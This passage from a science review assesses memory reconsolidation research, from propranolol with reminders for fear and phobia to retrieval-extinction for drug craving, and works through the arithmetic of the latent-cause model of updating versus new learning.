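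On the second day, 40 of the 60 participants saw the CS+ once as a reminder. Half of these 40 had taken 40 milligrams of propranolol 90 minutes earlier, and the other half had taken a placebo. They took the drug in advance because it needs an hour or two to reach its peak level in the blood. The remaining 20 participants took propranolol but had no reminder.

On the third day, the placebo group still blinked harder at the CS+, but the group given propranolol and a reminder did not. Based on the published statistics, fear fell by about 1.3 standard deviations more with propranolol than with placebo, which is a very large effect. Everyone then went through extinction and received a few shocks without pictures. Fear returned in the placebo group but not in the group given both propranolol and a reminder. People who had taken propranolol without a reminder still showed fear before extinction,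 and it returned after the shocks.

Unlike the 2010 retrieval-extinction study, this one compared the changes in the two groups directly, and the difference was significant (*p* < 0.001). Since the participants took the pill before the reminder, propranolol might have weakened retrieval. But the two groups startled equally at the reminder, and the same laboratory later obtained the effect when participants took the pill after the reminder.

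### Knowing without startling

Propranolol did not affect whether people expected a shock. Those who no longer startled at the CS+ still rated a shock as likely when they saw it. This is a useful control because it shows that they had not forgotten the first day or confused the two pictures.

The participants still had a stored association between the picture and the shock, and could report it, which limits what "erasure" can mean. Kindt and her co-authors think the brain stores this knowledge in the hippocampus and the emotional association in the amygdala, where propranolol acts. A later review from Amsterdam, *New avenues for treating emotional memory disorders*, describes the treatment as erasing the "affective component" of a memory while leaving the recollection unchanged.

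Even that narrower claim goes beyond the data. The amygdala's association may be gone, or it may remain and no longer affect the startle reflex. Kindt and colleagues acknowledged that no behavioural procedure could distinguish a lost memory from one that a person cannot retrieve. In a 2010 experiment by Marieke Soeter and Merel Kindt, propranolol taken 90 minutes before a reminder abolished the startle difference but not the difference in skin conductance. One can argue that sweating reflects the expectation of a shock and startle reflects fear. But retrieval-extinction studies often treat skin conductance as the measure of fear, so a person considered cured in a propranolol study could still count as afraid by their measure.

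Elsey (2020), in *Fighting against fear*, reviews the follow-up experiments. Several make the effect look more like a change in a particular memory. When people had learned to fear two cues, propranolol affected only their fear of the cue used in the reminder, and they did not relearn that fear unusually fast. The startle response also did not return when the experimenters changed the context. The drug worked when taken immediately or one hour after the reminder, but not two hours after.

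In a further experiment, Kindt and Soeter found that taking propranolol with the reminder eliminated the startle response to the cue only in people who had slept before being tested. Those tested on the same day, up to 12 hours later, still startled. This is a problem for the state-dependency account, which holds that people fail to retrieve the memory because the drug has worn off. After 12 hours, about the same amount of the drug should remain in the body whether or not a person has slept. A more direct test would be to give a second dose of propranolol just before the memory test, but no controlled human experiment had done this when Elsey reviewed the evidence.

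Almost all the support comes from one laboratory. Elsey's table lists ten fear-conditioning experiments in which propranolol worked, and Kindt was an author of all ten. It also lists three in which the drug failed, two of them from her laboratory. Other researchers ran the third, but they measured only skin conductance, so it was not a fair test of the startle effect.

### How surprising must the reminder be?

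The Amsterdam group also tested whether the reminder has to produce a prediction error. In an early experiment, they removed the shock electrodes before showing the CS+, so participants did not expect a shock and learned nothing from its absence. Propranolol then had no effect.

Sevenster, Beckers and Kindt (2013), in *Prediction error governs pharmacologically induced amnesia for learned fear*, tested the idea with a shock at the reminder. When all three CS+ presentations in training had ended in a shock, participants expected another the next day, and propranolol left their fear intact. When only one had ended in a shock, the shock at the reminder was more surprising, and propranolol abolished the startle response.

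This result is good evidence against the idea that propranolol merely improves extinction, because a reminder that ends in a shock is not an extinction trial. It is weaker evidence that destabilisation needs a prediction error at all. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule with a learning rate of 0.3, a shock still produces an error of 0.34 after three shocked trials, compared with 0.70 to 0.85 after three trials with only one shock, depending on which trial had the shock. Unless people learn much faster than this, the experiment compared a large error with a small one rather than with no error.

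A larger error is not always better. In a 2014 experiment by the same three researchers, the CS+ ended in a shock on every second trial, starting with the second. A person who had learned this pattern would expect a shock on the second trial of the next day but not on the first. The reminder consisted of one, two or four presentations of the CS+ without a shock, and all participants received propranolol afterward.

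| Presentations at the reminder | Supposed prediction error | Fear the next day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Intact |
| 2 | One | Strongly reduced |
| 4 | Several | Intact |

Four presentations had not extinguished the fear, yet the drug did not reduce it. The researchers proposed an intermediate state, which others have called limbo, in which the memory is no longer open to disruption but extinction has not yet begun. Researchers have reported a similar state in rats. If it exists, a reminder can fail by being too short or too long, and the range that works is narrow.

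### The laboratory repeats its own experiment

Stemerding, Stibbe and colleagues (2022), in *Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation*, repeated the 2014 experiment in the same laboratory. They registered their plan and tested 91 people, about 30 per group, compared with about 20 per group in the original. They deliberately changed two things. They replaced the pictures of a spider and a gun with coloured patterns, because people in a pilot study had not learned to tell the pictures apart. They also told participants that the shock would come on every other trial, whereas the original instructions had said only that it would come on 50% of trials.

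None of the three groups showed a clear startle difference on the first trial of day three. The difference should have been absent after two presentations but intact after one or four. The data were about ten times more likely if the groups did not differ than if they did. After three shocks without a picture, all three groups showed fear.

Stemerding and her co-authors warn that this result is not clear evidence of failure. The comparison needed two groups that were still afraid, and it did not have them on the critical trial. Propranolol could in principle have worked in everyone, but they think this unlikely because responses to the CS+ had not fallen since the first day. The difference between responses to the CS+ and the CS− had disappeared because people now also startled at the CS−, which they had not seen on day two. Averaged over the whole extinction session, all three groups startled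 more at the CS+ than at the CS−. But the fear did not extinguish in any group, which suggests that the participants had learned something different from those in 2014.

The researchers offer three reasonable explanations. The shocks were stronger than in the original study, which might have produced a memory too strong to destabilise, although adjusting for shock strength did not change the result. The clearer instructions might have made the missing shock look like a broken rule, so that people formed a new memory instead of changing the old one. Or the earlier reductions in fear might have had nothing to do with reconsolidation. The data do not establish which explanation is correct, but they show that the 2014 result is fragile.

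### Nine experiments in mice

Kindt also co-wrote the mouse study in which neither propranolol nor anisomycin reduced fear of a chamber. The team ran nine experiments, some of them twice. They varied the strength and number of shocks, the volume of the injection and the time of day, and in one experiment they added a tone. The closest result to an effect came from pooling two runs with a single stronger shock (*p* = 0.059). The team found no effect when they pooled two further experiments that used the same procedure (*p* = 0.47), so the first result was probably due to chance.

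One of the nine experiments tested whether the reminder had destabilised the memory. Earlier work had found that when a reminder destabilises this kind of memory, synapses in the hippocampus lose AMPA receptors containing the GluA2 subunit. The team killed mice an hour after the reminder and measured GluA2 at these synapses. Shocked mice had about as much GluA2 as mice that had never been shocked. The team concluded that the reminder had not destabilised the memory, which would explain why both drugs failed.

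Here the explanation has some support besides the failure of the drugs, because the marker of destabilisation did not change. But this is a null result from 10 or 11 mice per group, and the team had no group in which the marker did change, so we cannot tell whether the measurement would have detected destabilisation if it had occurred. The training and reminder had also worked before in the same laboratory with the same strain of mouse, and the team could not say why they no longer did.

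### The missing marker

As in the animal drug experiments, researchers judge whether the reminder destabilised the memory by whether the fear is lost. This circular reasoning is harder to avoid in people. If a fear survives propranolol, researchers can say that the reminder was too short, too long or not surprising enough, and they have no independent sign of destabilisation with which to check that explanation.

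Researchers try to rule out that the drug was inactive. Stemerding and colleagues cite a fall in heart rate and blood pressure in the 90 minutes after the pill as evidence that propranolol was active. But they had no placebo group, and they acknowledge that rest could have had the same effect. This is a serious possibility, because both measures fell about as much after placebo in a later trial in people with spider phobia, described below.

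In 2013, Sevenster and her co-authors believed they had found the missing marker in the change in people's shock expectancy. They reasoned that a reminder that changes what someone expects must have produced a prediction error. But in the 2014 experiment, expectancy fell after either two or four presentations, while propranolol worked only after two. In the 2022 replication, expectancy fell in 13 of the 31 people in the critical group, but those 13 startled no less than the other 18. The ratings may detect prediction error but do not reliably detect destabilisation. Researchers also calculate the change from ratings made on the third day, which is too late to adjust the reminder.

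A doctoral thesis, *Prediction errors in changing fear*, aimed to develop a physiological marker of prediction error. Even a perfect marker could not confirm that a memory had destabilised, because prediction error is thought to be necessary for destabilisation but not sufficient.

Animal researchers have better candidates. Besides GluA2, *Over the Edge* (Filmer, Peters and colleagues, 2022) mentions calcineurin, an enzyme whose level in the amygdala differs between reconsolidation, limbo and extinction. But measuring these molecules requires brain tissue, so it cannot be done in a person, or in a rat that must take a memory test the next day.

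To avoid circular reasoning, researchers would need a sign of destabilisation that they can measure in a living person around the time of the reminder. They could validate a candidate sign by measuring it in all participants, then giving half propranolol and half a placebo. If it does indicate destabilisation, people who show it should lose their fear with propranolol but not with placebo, and people who don't show it should stay afraid with either pill. The researchers would then fix a cut-off before running a new study. If people above the cut-off took propranolol and stayed afraid, the hypothesis would have failed a fair test.

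Without a marker, the best test is a detailed prediction that does not follow from other theories. A good example is the 2014 pattern, in which the drug works after two presentations but not after one or four. Neither a placebo effect nor a general calming effect of propranolol would produce this pattern, so a replication in which the control groups stayed clearly afraid would be informative whatever the result.

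### Treating a fear of spiders

The most striking clinical result comes from a 2015 study by Soeter and Kindt of people who were very afraid of spiders, though not necessarily diagnosed with a phobia. One group spent about two minutes near a tarantula and then took propranolol. Four days later, everyone in that group touched a tarantula. People who took a placebo after the same exposure did not improve, nor did those who took propranolol without the exposure. The first group did not report less fear at 11 days but did at three months, and the improvement lasted at least a year.

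Later studies have not reproduced such a clear contrast. Filmer and colleagues tried to find how long exposure can last before propranolol stops working. They exposed 23 people to a tarantula for about 3 minutes and 20 people for about 14 minutes, then gave both groups the drug. The longer exposure was meant to put the memory into a limbo state, in which propranolol should have no effect, but both groups improved greatly and by about the same amount. The range of exposure times that works may be wider for an old, strong fear than for one learned in a laboratory. The study had no placebo group, however, so the exposure itself or belief in the treatment could also explain the improvement.

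Two other trials, one for fear of spiders and one for fear of public speaking, did include a placebo. Fear fell substantially in both, but propranolol did not reliably reduce it more than the placebo did.

Peters, Filmer and colleagues (2025), in *Re-encountering the phobic cue within days after a reconsolidation intervention is crucial*, then ran a double-blind trial with 69 people diagnosed with spider phobia. They all approached a tarantula in an open terrarium and kept their hands on a glass box in front of it while the experimenter sprayed the spider with water to make it move. This took a few minutes, and they received a pill immediately afterwards. The groups differed in which pill they received and when they next encountered spiders in the laboratory.

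| People | Pill | Next meeting with spiders | Approach to the tarantula over one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | Propranolol | After 2 days | Closest |
| 25 | Placebo | After 2 days | Less close |
| 22 | Propranolol | After 4 weeks | No better than placebo |

Two days after treatment, both groups had improved. The evidence that propranolol had worked better than placebo was inconclusive for the tarantula, and for a house spider the evidence suggested no advantage. But over the following year, people who had taken propranolol and met spiders again within days approached the tarantula more closely than those who had taken the placebo. The data were about 35 times more likely if these groups differed than if they did not. The evidence for a difference in self-rated fear over the whole year was much weaker, at about 2 to 1.

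The trial casts doubt on the idea that a single pill removes the fear. If the drug had erased the emotional association within a day or so, it should not matter whether the person next met a spider after two days or four weeks. Peters and her co-authors had set out to test this, and they concluded that the reminder and pill alone are not enough. They suggest that people also need to discover soon afterwards that they can approach a spider without panic. This sounds much like ordinary exposure therapy, with propranolol perhaps making its benefit last longer.

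The trial also does not show that an early meeting with spiders matters more after propranolol than after a placebo, because no group took the placebo and waited four weeks. Meeting spiders within days might help anyone who has just spent several minutes with a tarantula. Between one and three months after treatment, the placebo group, which had not waited, reported less fear than the propranolol group that had. A trial that included the missing fourth group would separate the effect of the pill from that of the early meeting. The year-long comparison of approach to the tarantula is also limited to the 51 people who came back to the laboratory.

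### Post-traumatic stress disorder

Alain Brunet and colleagues began testing propranolol for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) before Kindt's first experiment. In their 2008 study, patients recalled their trauma and then took propranolol or a placebo. A week later, those who had taken propranolol reacted less strongly to a recorded description of the event. In three further trials, which the group published together in 2011, symptoms improved rapidly over repeated sessions, but there was no placebo group and the patients knew what they were taking.

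In 2015, Nellie Wood and colleagues found no benefit from recalling a trauma under propranolol or two other drug treatments. Their patients had only mild to moderate PTSD and reacted weakly to the recordings, which left little room for improvement. Brunet's group reported positive results from a placebo-controlled trial in 2018, but a later trial by Pascal Roullet and colleagues was disappointing.

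Elsey suggests that recalling a trauma exactly as it happened may not destabilise the memory, because the recall contains nothing unexpected. In a case series, Kindt and Arnold van Emmerik asked four patients to imagine a different course of events at the worst moment of the trauma, then gave them propranolol. Three improved significantly, but the cause is unknown because there was no placebo control.

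Elsey also warns that large trials could produce false negatives if they begin before researchers know which reminders work. This is a fair concern, but small or uncontrolled trials can produce false positives just as easily. Researchers can find out whether propranolol helps by comparing it with a placebo in enough people, even if they don't know how it works. To show that it works by disrupting reconsolidation, they would also need a group of patients who take propranolol on a day when they do not recall the trauma.

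## A reminder before extinction for drug cues

Most of the experiments described so far concerned memories of unpleasant events. If retrieval makes stored associations changeable in general, a reminder before extinction should also weaken memories of reward, and many researchers have tested this with drugs. The people, places and equipment that someone repeatedly encounters along with a drug become CSs, and the drug's effect is the US. These cues can cause craving long after the person stops taking the drug. Therapists have tried to extinguish the craving by presenting the cues without the drug, but this does not usually prevent relapse once patients return to their old surroundings, as one would expect from renewal.

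Reward memories test the hypothesis separately because they produce different behaviour. A frightened rat stops moving, whereas a rat that wants a drug goes to where it received the drug or works to get more. A reminder that merely calmed animals might reduce freezing, but it would be less likely to stop them from looking for heroin. People with an addiction have also learned their drug cues over years, so their memories are much older and stronger than a fear learned in an experiment.

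### Cocaine, morphine and heroin in rats

*A Memory Retrieval-Extinction Procedure to Prevent Drug Craving and Relapse*, by Xue and colleagues in Beijing (2012), reports seven behavioural experiments in rats. In three of them, the rats received a drug in one chamber and salt water in another, and came to prefer the drug chamber. Ordinary extinction consisted of daily 55-minute sessions without the drug. Other groups had the first ten minutes as a reminder, then a gap, then the remaining 45 minutes.

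In the other four experiments, the rats learned to poke their noses into a device to receive an infusion of cocaine or heroin. During extinction, poking had no effect. Each day, the rats had either 195 minutes of extinction without a break or a 15-minute reminder, a gap and then 180 minutes of extinction.

| Drug | What the rats had learned | Test for its return | Gaps tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine | To prefer a chamber | A dose of cocaine | 10 minutes, 1 hour, 6 hours |
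| Morphine | To prefer a chamber | A dose of morphine | 10 minutes, 1 hour, 6 hours |
| Cocaine | To prefer a chamber | Passage of time | 10 minutes, 1 hour, 6 hours |
| Cocaine | To poke for the drug | A dose of cocaine | 10 minutes, 6 hours |
| Heroin | To poke for the drug | A dose of heroin | 10 minutes |
| Cocaine | To poke for the drug | Passage of time | 10 minutes |
| Cocaine | To poke for the drug | Return to the training chamber | 10 minutes |

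A ten-minute gap between the reminder and extinction reduced the return of the old behaviour in all seven experiments. A one-hour gap also worked, but a six-hour gap did not. The groups were small, with 9 to 11 rats for morphine and only six or seven for heroin.

The reminder completely prevented the preference for the drug chamber from returning, but it was less effective against nose-poking. Reminded rats still poked more at the test than they had in their last extinction session, so part of what they had learned must have survived. Xue and colleagues suggest that the procedure mainly changes the association between cue and drug, and has less effect on the association between an action and its result. That may be right, but stronger extinction would also produce a partial reduction.

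An eighth experiment measured PKMζ, an enzyme thought to help maintain long-term memories. Extinction alone raised its level in the infralimbic cortex, a frontal region that supports extinction memories, and lowered it in the basolateral amygdala, which supports the original drug memory. A reminder ten minutes before extinction made both changes larger. The researchers thought the procedure might strengthen the extinction memory and weaken the original. But since extinction alone changed the enzyme in the same directions, the reminder may simply have made extinction more effective.

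### Why the effect looks stronger than for fear

The amount of treatment may partly explain why Kredlow and her co-authors found a benefit in animals for reward memories but not for fear memories. A typical fear experiment has one reminder and one extinction session, whereas the heroin rats had both every day for 14 days. If a reminder only sometimes destabilises a memory, 14 reminders are more likely to do so than one. The rat also starts an extinction session 14 extra times, which could strengthen extinction.

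There may also be a real difference between fear and reward memories. *Retrieval-Extinction and Relapse Prevention* (Kuijer, Ferragud and Milton, 2020) describes an experiment on a food cue in which the reminder stopped working when the experimenters blocked a type of calcium channel that destabilisation requires. With fear memories, Cahill and colleagues had seen a benefit from the reminder even when they gave a drug that blocks destabilisation. The food result is the best evidence that a reminder changes the original reward memory, although blocking these channels may also impair extinction itself.

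The drug literature also has fewer close replications, and later successes mostly used other drugs or schedules. For example, *Post-retrieval Extinction Prevents Reconsolidation of Methamphetamine Memory Traces* found that rats sought methamphetamine less when extinction came an hour after the reminder, even after 28 days of abstinence.

With nicotine, the reminder had the opposite effect. The review *Targeting the Reconsolidation of Licit Drug Memories to Prevent Relapse* describes an experiment by Struik and colleagues in which rats had 16 extinction sessions, each ten minutes after a reminder. These rats sought nicotine more than rats given no reminder, both during extinction and in a later test of spontaneous recovery. According to the original report, *Detrimental Effects of a Retrieval-Extinction Procedure on Nicotine Seeking*, the reminder did not impair the extinction of cocaine seeking.

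### Craving in heroin users

Xue and colleagues also tested 66 detoxified heroin users in an inpatient setting. On the first day, participants rated their craving before and after watching a five-minute neutral video and a five-minute heroin video. On each of the next two days, they had an hour of extinction with heroin cues. One group of 22 watched a heroin video ten minutes before each session, a second watched one six hours before, and a third watched a neutral video ten minutes before.

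The researchers repeated the craving test 1, 30 and 180 days after treatment. Heroin cues caused less craving in the ten-minute group than in the neutral-video group at all three tests, while the six-hour group did not benefit. Each group had 16 to 18 people left at the last test. The researchers also reported smaller rises in blood pressure, but the overall difference between the groups was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.09), and heart rate did not differ.

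The six-hour group is the most valuable part of this design because it watched as much heroin video as the ten-minute group, so five extra minutes of cues cannot explain the result. However, the researchers measured craving but not whether anyone took heroin again. The review *GABAB receptor modulation during drug-memory reconsolidation* makes the same point and concludes that the study does not show that the procedure prevents relapse.

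### Fewer cigarettes, but no more quitting

Germeroth, Carpenter and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of a Brief Memory Updating Intervention on Smoking Behavior*, measured smoking as well as craving. They split 88 smokers, all willing to try to quit, randomly into two groups. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the participants had smoked for 28 years on average and had gone three days without a cigarette before treatment. In each of two sessions, one group watched a five-minute video of smoking and the other watched a neutral video of the same length. Both groups waited ten minutes and then spent an hour looking at smoking cues.

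A month later, smoking cues caused about 0.44 standard deviations less craving in the people who had watched the smoking video (*p* = 0.04). They also smoked 2.4 fewer cigarettes a day than the others (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 4.5). But the groups did not differ in days without smoking, how many people lapsed or relapsed, or urine cotinine, a breakdown product of nicotine.

The two biological measures, carbon monoxide and cotinine, gave conflicting results. *Renewal and reacquisition of substance-associated relapse*, a review, reports that the reminded group exhaled less carbon monoxide at one month, which supports their reports of smoking less. However, carbon monoxide reflects only the last several hours of smoking, whereas cotinine reflects the last few days. A modest reduction in smoking is plausible, but the trial found no evidence that the reminder helped people stop.

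The timing of the craving result is also odd. A 2018 meta-analysis, *Modulation of naturalistic maladaptive memories using behavioural and pharmacological reconsolidation-interfering strategies*, lists no difference in craving at two weeks. If the treatment had rewritten the memory within hours, the benefit should have appeared by then. At one month, craving was lower even for cues that the smokers had not seen during treatment. Such a broad effect would be useful in practice, but in fear experiments the effect attributed to reconsolidation was limited to the reminder cue. The trial also had no six-hour group, so it cannot show that the timing of the reminder mattered.

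Barnabe, Gamache and colleagues (2022), in *A novel stress-based intervention reduces cigarette use in non-treatment seeking smokers*, did not find the same benefit. The team, which included Karim Nader, who led the anisomycin experiment of 2000, assigned 76 smokers to do either stressful or easy mental arithmetic and then watch a smoking video or a neutral one. Ten minutes later, everyone had an hour of extinction. Among the 62 people analysed, the smoking video had no significant effect on cigarette use.

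The stressful arithmetic seemed to matter more. Six weeks later, people who had done it had cut their smoking by 26%, compared with 10% for the others, although the direct comparison narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.052). Barnabe and colleagues could not tell whether stress had helped to change the old memory or had strengthened extinction. The smoking video showed no benefit, but this is not a decisive failure to replicate, because participants had one treatment session instead of two and were not trying to quit. The video also did not increase craving when it followed the arithmetic, so it may have been a poor reminder.

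### Smaller trials of craving

In *A virtual reality study on postretrieval extinction of smoking memory reconsolidation* (Zandonai, Benvegnù and colleagues, 2021), 46 smokers visited a simulation of the place where they usually smoked. The reminder lasted only 15 seconds. The next day, the simulation significantly increased craving in people who had no reminder and in people who had a reminder with no gap before extinction, but not in those who had a reminder and a 15-minute gap.

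This is weak evidence of a difference between the groups. The increase in the key group just missed significance (*p* = 0.054), and its effect size, 0.44, was close to the 0.49 and 0.53 in the other two groups. The key group was also the smallest, with 13 people, so a similar increase was less likely to reach significance.

Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Post‐Retrieval Strategies to Reduce Drug Craving in Methamphetamine Use Disorders*, studied 46 people in a compulsory rehabilitation centre. All watched a drug video as a reminder. One group then had extinction, another played Tetris, and the third did nothing further. A month later, the extinction group reported less craving than the reminder-only group before seeing any cues, but not after watching drug videos. Even the first difference (*t* = 1.73, with 13 people in each group) is significant only on a one-tailed test.

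By contrast, skin conductance responses to drug pictures a day after treatment were larger in the extinction group than in either of the other groups. Everyone had a reminder, so the study could not test whether the reminder improved extinction. The participants also had no access to drugs, so it could not measure drug use. *Effect of conditioned stimuli-triggered memory retrieval-extinction in patients with methamphetamine use disorder* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025), another trial of the procedure for methamphetamine, also focused on craving.

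Less craving does not necessarily mean less drug use. The 2018 meta-analysis includes Hon and colleagues' study of 32 heavy drinkers, half of whom practised thinking differently about alcohol after a reminder. This half scored lower on one measure of craving a week later but drank no less. In Barnabe's trial, the stressed group smoked less without reporting less craving.

### Using a drug as the reminder

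A picture or video may retrieve only some of a person's many associations with a drug. A dose of the drug might retrieve them all, since every cue predicts the drug's effect. Kuijer and colleagues describe a rat experiment from *A novel UCS memory retrieval-extinction procedure to inhibit relapse to drug seeking* (Luo, Xue and colleagues, 2015), in which injecting cocaine before extinction reduced the later return of cocaine seeking. Methylphenidate, a prescription stimulant, also worked as the reminder.

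Doctors would be reluctant to give heroin to someone trying to stop, but many patients already take methadone, a longer-acting opioid, as treatment. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of a methadone-initiated memory reconsolidation updating procedure*, enrolled 83 men at methadone clinics in China. Over four weeks, two groups each had 12 half-hour sessions of exposure to heroin cues, which began ten minutes after taking methadone in one group and six hours after in the other. A third group took methadone without cue sessions.

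The trial provides the best evidence of an effect on drug use, because the researchers tested urine for morphine at each of five monthly visits and counted missed tests as relapses. At any given time, people in the ten-minute group were less than half as likely to relapse as those who took only methadone (hazard ratio 0.43, 95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.83). The six-hour group did not do significantly better than the methadone-only group.

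That hazard ratio compares the ten-minute group with the methadone-only group, which had no extinction, so it does not isolate the effect of the reminder. The relevant comparison is between the ten-minute and six-hour groups. The researchers also excluded seven people who had completed less than 80% of the sessions. Only the cue groups had sessions to attend. If all seven people came from those groups, excluding them may have left the cue groups with the more committed patients.

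It is also unclear why methadone would destabilise the memory. These patients took it regularly, so a dose should have produced little prediction error. If an expected dose is enough to destabilise the memory, this should have happened just as often in the methadone-only group.

### When the reminder comes last

The clearest evidence against the reconsolidation account comes from rats that had learned to work for alcoholic beer. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Retrieval-Extinction Procedures in Preventing Relapse* (Hutton-Bedbrook and McNally, 2013) describes these experiments, which McNally ran with Millan and colleagues. Ordinary extinction lasted an hour a day. Rats that instead had ten minutes of extinction, a break and then another 50 minutes showed less return of beer seeking in the original chamber. The protection was similar when the 50 minutes came first and the ten minutes followed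 70 minutes later.

As in the fear experiments with a late reminder, the ten minutes came too late to destabilise the memory before that day's extinction, and the next day's extinction was almost 22 hours away. The 50-minute session without reward should itself produce extinction. A defender might instead call that session the reminder and the ten minutes after it the extinction, but if such a long session also destabilises the memory, a short reminder has no special role.

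In another experiment, beer was available again, but each successive reward required more responses. Rats that had gone through retrieval-extinction worked harder for the beer than rats that had ordinary extinction, and both groups worked harder than rats that had never been trained. If retrieval-extinction had erased the association, the rats that went through it should have behaved more like the untrained rats. This test may be closer to human relapse than the usual ones, because a person who relapses actually gets the drug.

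Kuijer and colleagues add that retrieval-extinction did not slow the relearning of alcohol seeking in a separate study. Slow relearning would not have proved erasure, but other procedures can produce it. In *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, animals quickly relearned to lick in response to an alcohol cue after ordinary extinction, but relearned much more slowly if the experimenters had also given them alcohol at unpredictable times between the cues.

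Stronger extinction can explain most of the drug results, including why the gap between sessions matters. Xue and colleagues suggest that a second extinction session may strengthen the memory of the first if it comes while that memory is still consolidating. A gap of ten minutes or an hour would then be short enough and six hours too long, and the order of the shorter and longer sessions would not matter. This account does not explain why the rats worked harder for beer, as Hutton-Bedbrook and McNally acknowledge, but erasure explains it even less well.

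Kuijer and colleagues propose replacing the reminder with a visit to an unfamiliar place. If extinction still improved, retrieving the drug memory could not be the cause. A simpler test in people would be to show the short drug video after the hour of cues instead of before it. None of the human trials described here included a group tested this way.

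## A theory of when an old memory is changed

None of the researchers who ran the experiments described so far could predict whether a particular reminder would lead an animal to change an old memory or form a new one. Gershman and colleagues tried to derive the answer mathematically from what the animal has reason to believe. When a rat hears a familiar tone without the usual shock, it could conclude that it is still in the situation where tones lead to shocks, and it should then revise its belief about how often they do. Or it could conclude that the situation has changed, and it should then keep the old belief and start a new one.

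### What the rat infers

Gershman and colleagues call these situations latent causes because the rat cannot observe them directly. The rat has to work out which one is responsible for each trial, and they assume it does so by Bayesian inference, a rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. It starts with a prior, how probable each cause seemed beforehand, and multiplies it by the likelihood, how probable that cause made the events that followed. Scaling the results to add up to 1 gives the posterior, written *q*, which is the rat's revised belief about each cause.

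The prior reflects two assumptions. One is that a few causes explain most experiences. The other is that causes tend to persist, so events close together in time probably share one. In the model, each cause gets a prior weight:

weight of an old cause = the sum of 1/(time since the trial) over all earlier trials assigned to it

weight of a new cause = α, set at 0.1

Suppose a rat receives three pairings of tone and shock, one time unit apart, and hears the tone again a day later. Gershman and colleagues treat a day as 20 time units, so the old cause has a weight of 1/20 + 1/21 + 1/22, or about 0.143. Before hearing the tone again, the rat gives the old cause a probability of 0.143/(0.143 + 0.1), or 59%.

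The tone then ends without a shock. Each cause *k* has its own association between tone and shock, *w*ₖ. For simplicity, suppose that conditioning has brought the old cause's association to 1, while a new cause starts at 0. The old cause therefore predicts a shock, and with the published settings the shock's absence multiplies that cause's score by 0.287 relative to the new one. The tone raises the old cause's relative score by a factor of about 1.58, because that cause has produced tones before. The old cause's score is therefore 0.143 × 0.287 × 1.58, or 0.065, against 0.1 for the new cause. Its posterior is 0.065/0.165, or 0.39, so the rat now considers a new cause somewhat more likely.

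### How much of the old association changes

The rat does not have to commit itself to one cause. The review *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* stresses that a learner can divide its belief between an old and a new cause on the same trial. What it learns is divided in the same way:

*w*ₖ ← *w*ₖ + η*x* · *q*ₖ(*r* − *w*ₖ*x*)

Here *x* is 1 if the tone is present and 0 if not, and *r* and η are the outcome and learning rate from the Rescorla–Wagner rule. If the rat is certain that only one cause exists, *q* is 1 and the formula becomes that rule. Otherwise each association changes in proportion to the rat's belief that that association's cause is active.

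Suppose the old cause has *w* = 1 and the rat hears ten tones without a shock, with η = 0.3 and *q* held fixed. If *q* is 0.9, each tone removes 27% of the old association, which falls to about 0.04 after all ten. If *q* is 0.1, each tone removes 3%, and the association falls to about 0.74.

The two rats would look almost the same at the end of extinction. In the model, how strongly a rat expects a shock depends on how strongly each cause predicts one, weighted by how probable that cause is. The first rat's expectation is 0.9 × 0.04, or about 0.04, and the second rat's is 0.1 × 0.74, or about 0.07. But if something later convinces both rats that the old cause is back, the first rat's expectation will be 0.04 and the second's will be 0.74. In this theory, overwriting is a fall in the old cause's *w*, and gating is a fall in its *q*.

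The full model produces spontaneous recovery by letting *q* change from trial to trial. If a single conditioning trial took place 21 time units ago and a single extinction trial one unit ago, they contribute 0.048 and 1 to the prior, so the rat strongly favours the extinction cause. After another 200 units they contribute 0.0045 and 0.0050, so the rat gives nearly half the weight to the old association, which has not changed.

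Under this theory, spontaneous recovery can never be complete, because the passage of time alone can make the older cause as probable as the newer one but not more probable. Gershman and colleagues acknowledge that a few experiments appear to have found complete recovery, and that their theory would need another mechanism to explain them.

### Two effects of prediction error

Prediction error has two opposing effects in the model. A larger error leaves more to correct, so the association should change more. But it also makes the old cause a worse explanation of what happened, so *q* falls and less of the correction reaches the old association.

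The example above can be repeated for different sizes of error by varying the strength of the shock that the old association predicts. In each case, the tone is played a day after conditioning and no shock follows.

| Prediction error | *q* for the old cause | Fall in the old association |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| 1.5 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 2.0 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

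The old association changes most when the error is of intermediate size. A small error gives the rat little reason to change anything, and after a very large one the rat concludes that it is somewhere new. This offers an explanation for why, as the propranolol experiments suggested, a reminder must be surprising to work but can also be too different from the original training. The size of error that changes the association most depends on the model's settings, and nobody can yet determine it for a real rat or patient.

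### Repeated updating during the gap

The most ambitious use of the model is to explain why a break after the first tone should matter when that tone is just another extinction trial. Gershman and colleagues assume that the rat keeps thinking about a trial after it ends. It works out *q* from its current associations, uses *q* to update them, then works out *q* again from the new ones, and so on. Each round takes one time unit, and the rat does at most three before its attention moves on.

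These rounds reinforce one another. In the example, the first round gives the old cause a posterior of 0.39 and lowers its association from 1 to 0.88. This makes the missing shock a little less surprising under the old cause, so the second round gives a posterior of 0.46 and lowers the association to 0.76. The third gives 0.52 and lowers the association to 0.64. The posterior is now above one half, so the rat attributes the reminder to the old cause.

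The length of the gap therefore affects the next tone in two ways. A longer gap allows more rounds, up to three, but it also makes it less likely that the next tone has the same cause as the reminder. Continuing the calculation for an ordinary extinction session and for the two gaps that Gershman and colleagues simulated gives these values:

| Time to the next tone | Rounds of updating | Old association at the next tone | *q* for the old cause on that tone |
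|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit (ordinary extinction) | 1 | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| 3 units (short gap) | 3 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| 100 units (long gap) | 3 | 0.64 | 0.25 |

In ordinary extinction, the rat attributes the first tone to a new cause, and the second tone follows so soon that it almost certainly has the same cause. After the short gap, the rat attributes the next tone to the old cause, and the rest of the extinction session weakens the old association. After the long gap, so much time has passed that the rat again infers a new cause. In the published simulations, fear returned after ordinary extinction and after the long gap, but not after the short one. This matches what Monfils and Schiller reported in rats and people.

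### Age, strength and place

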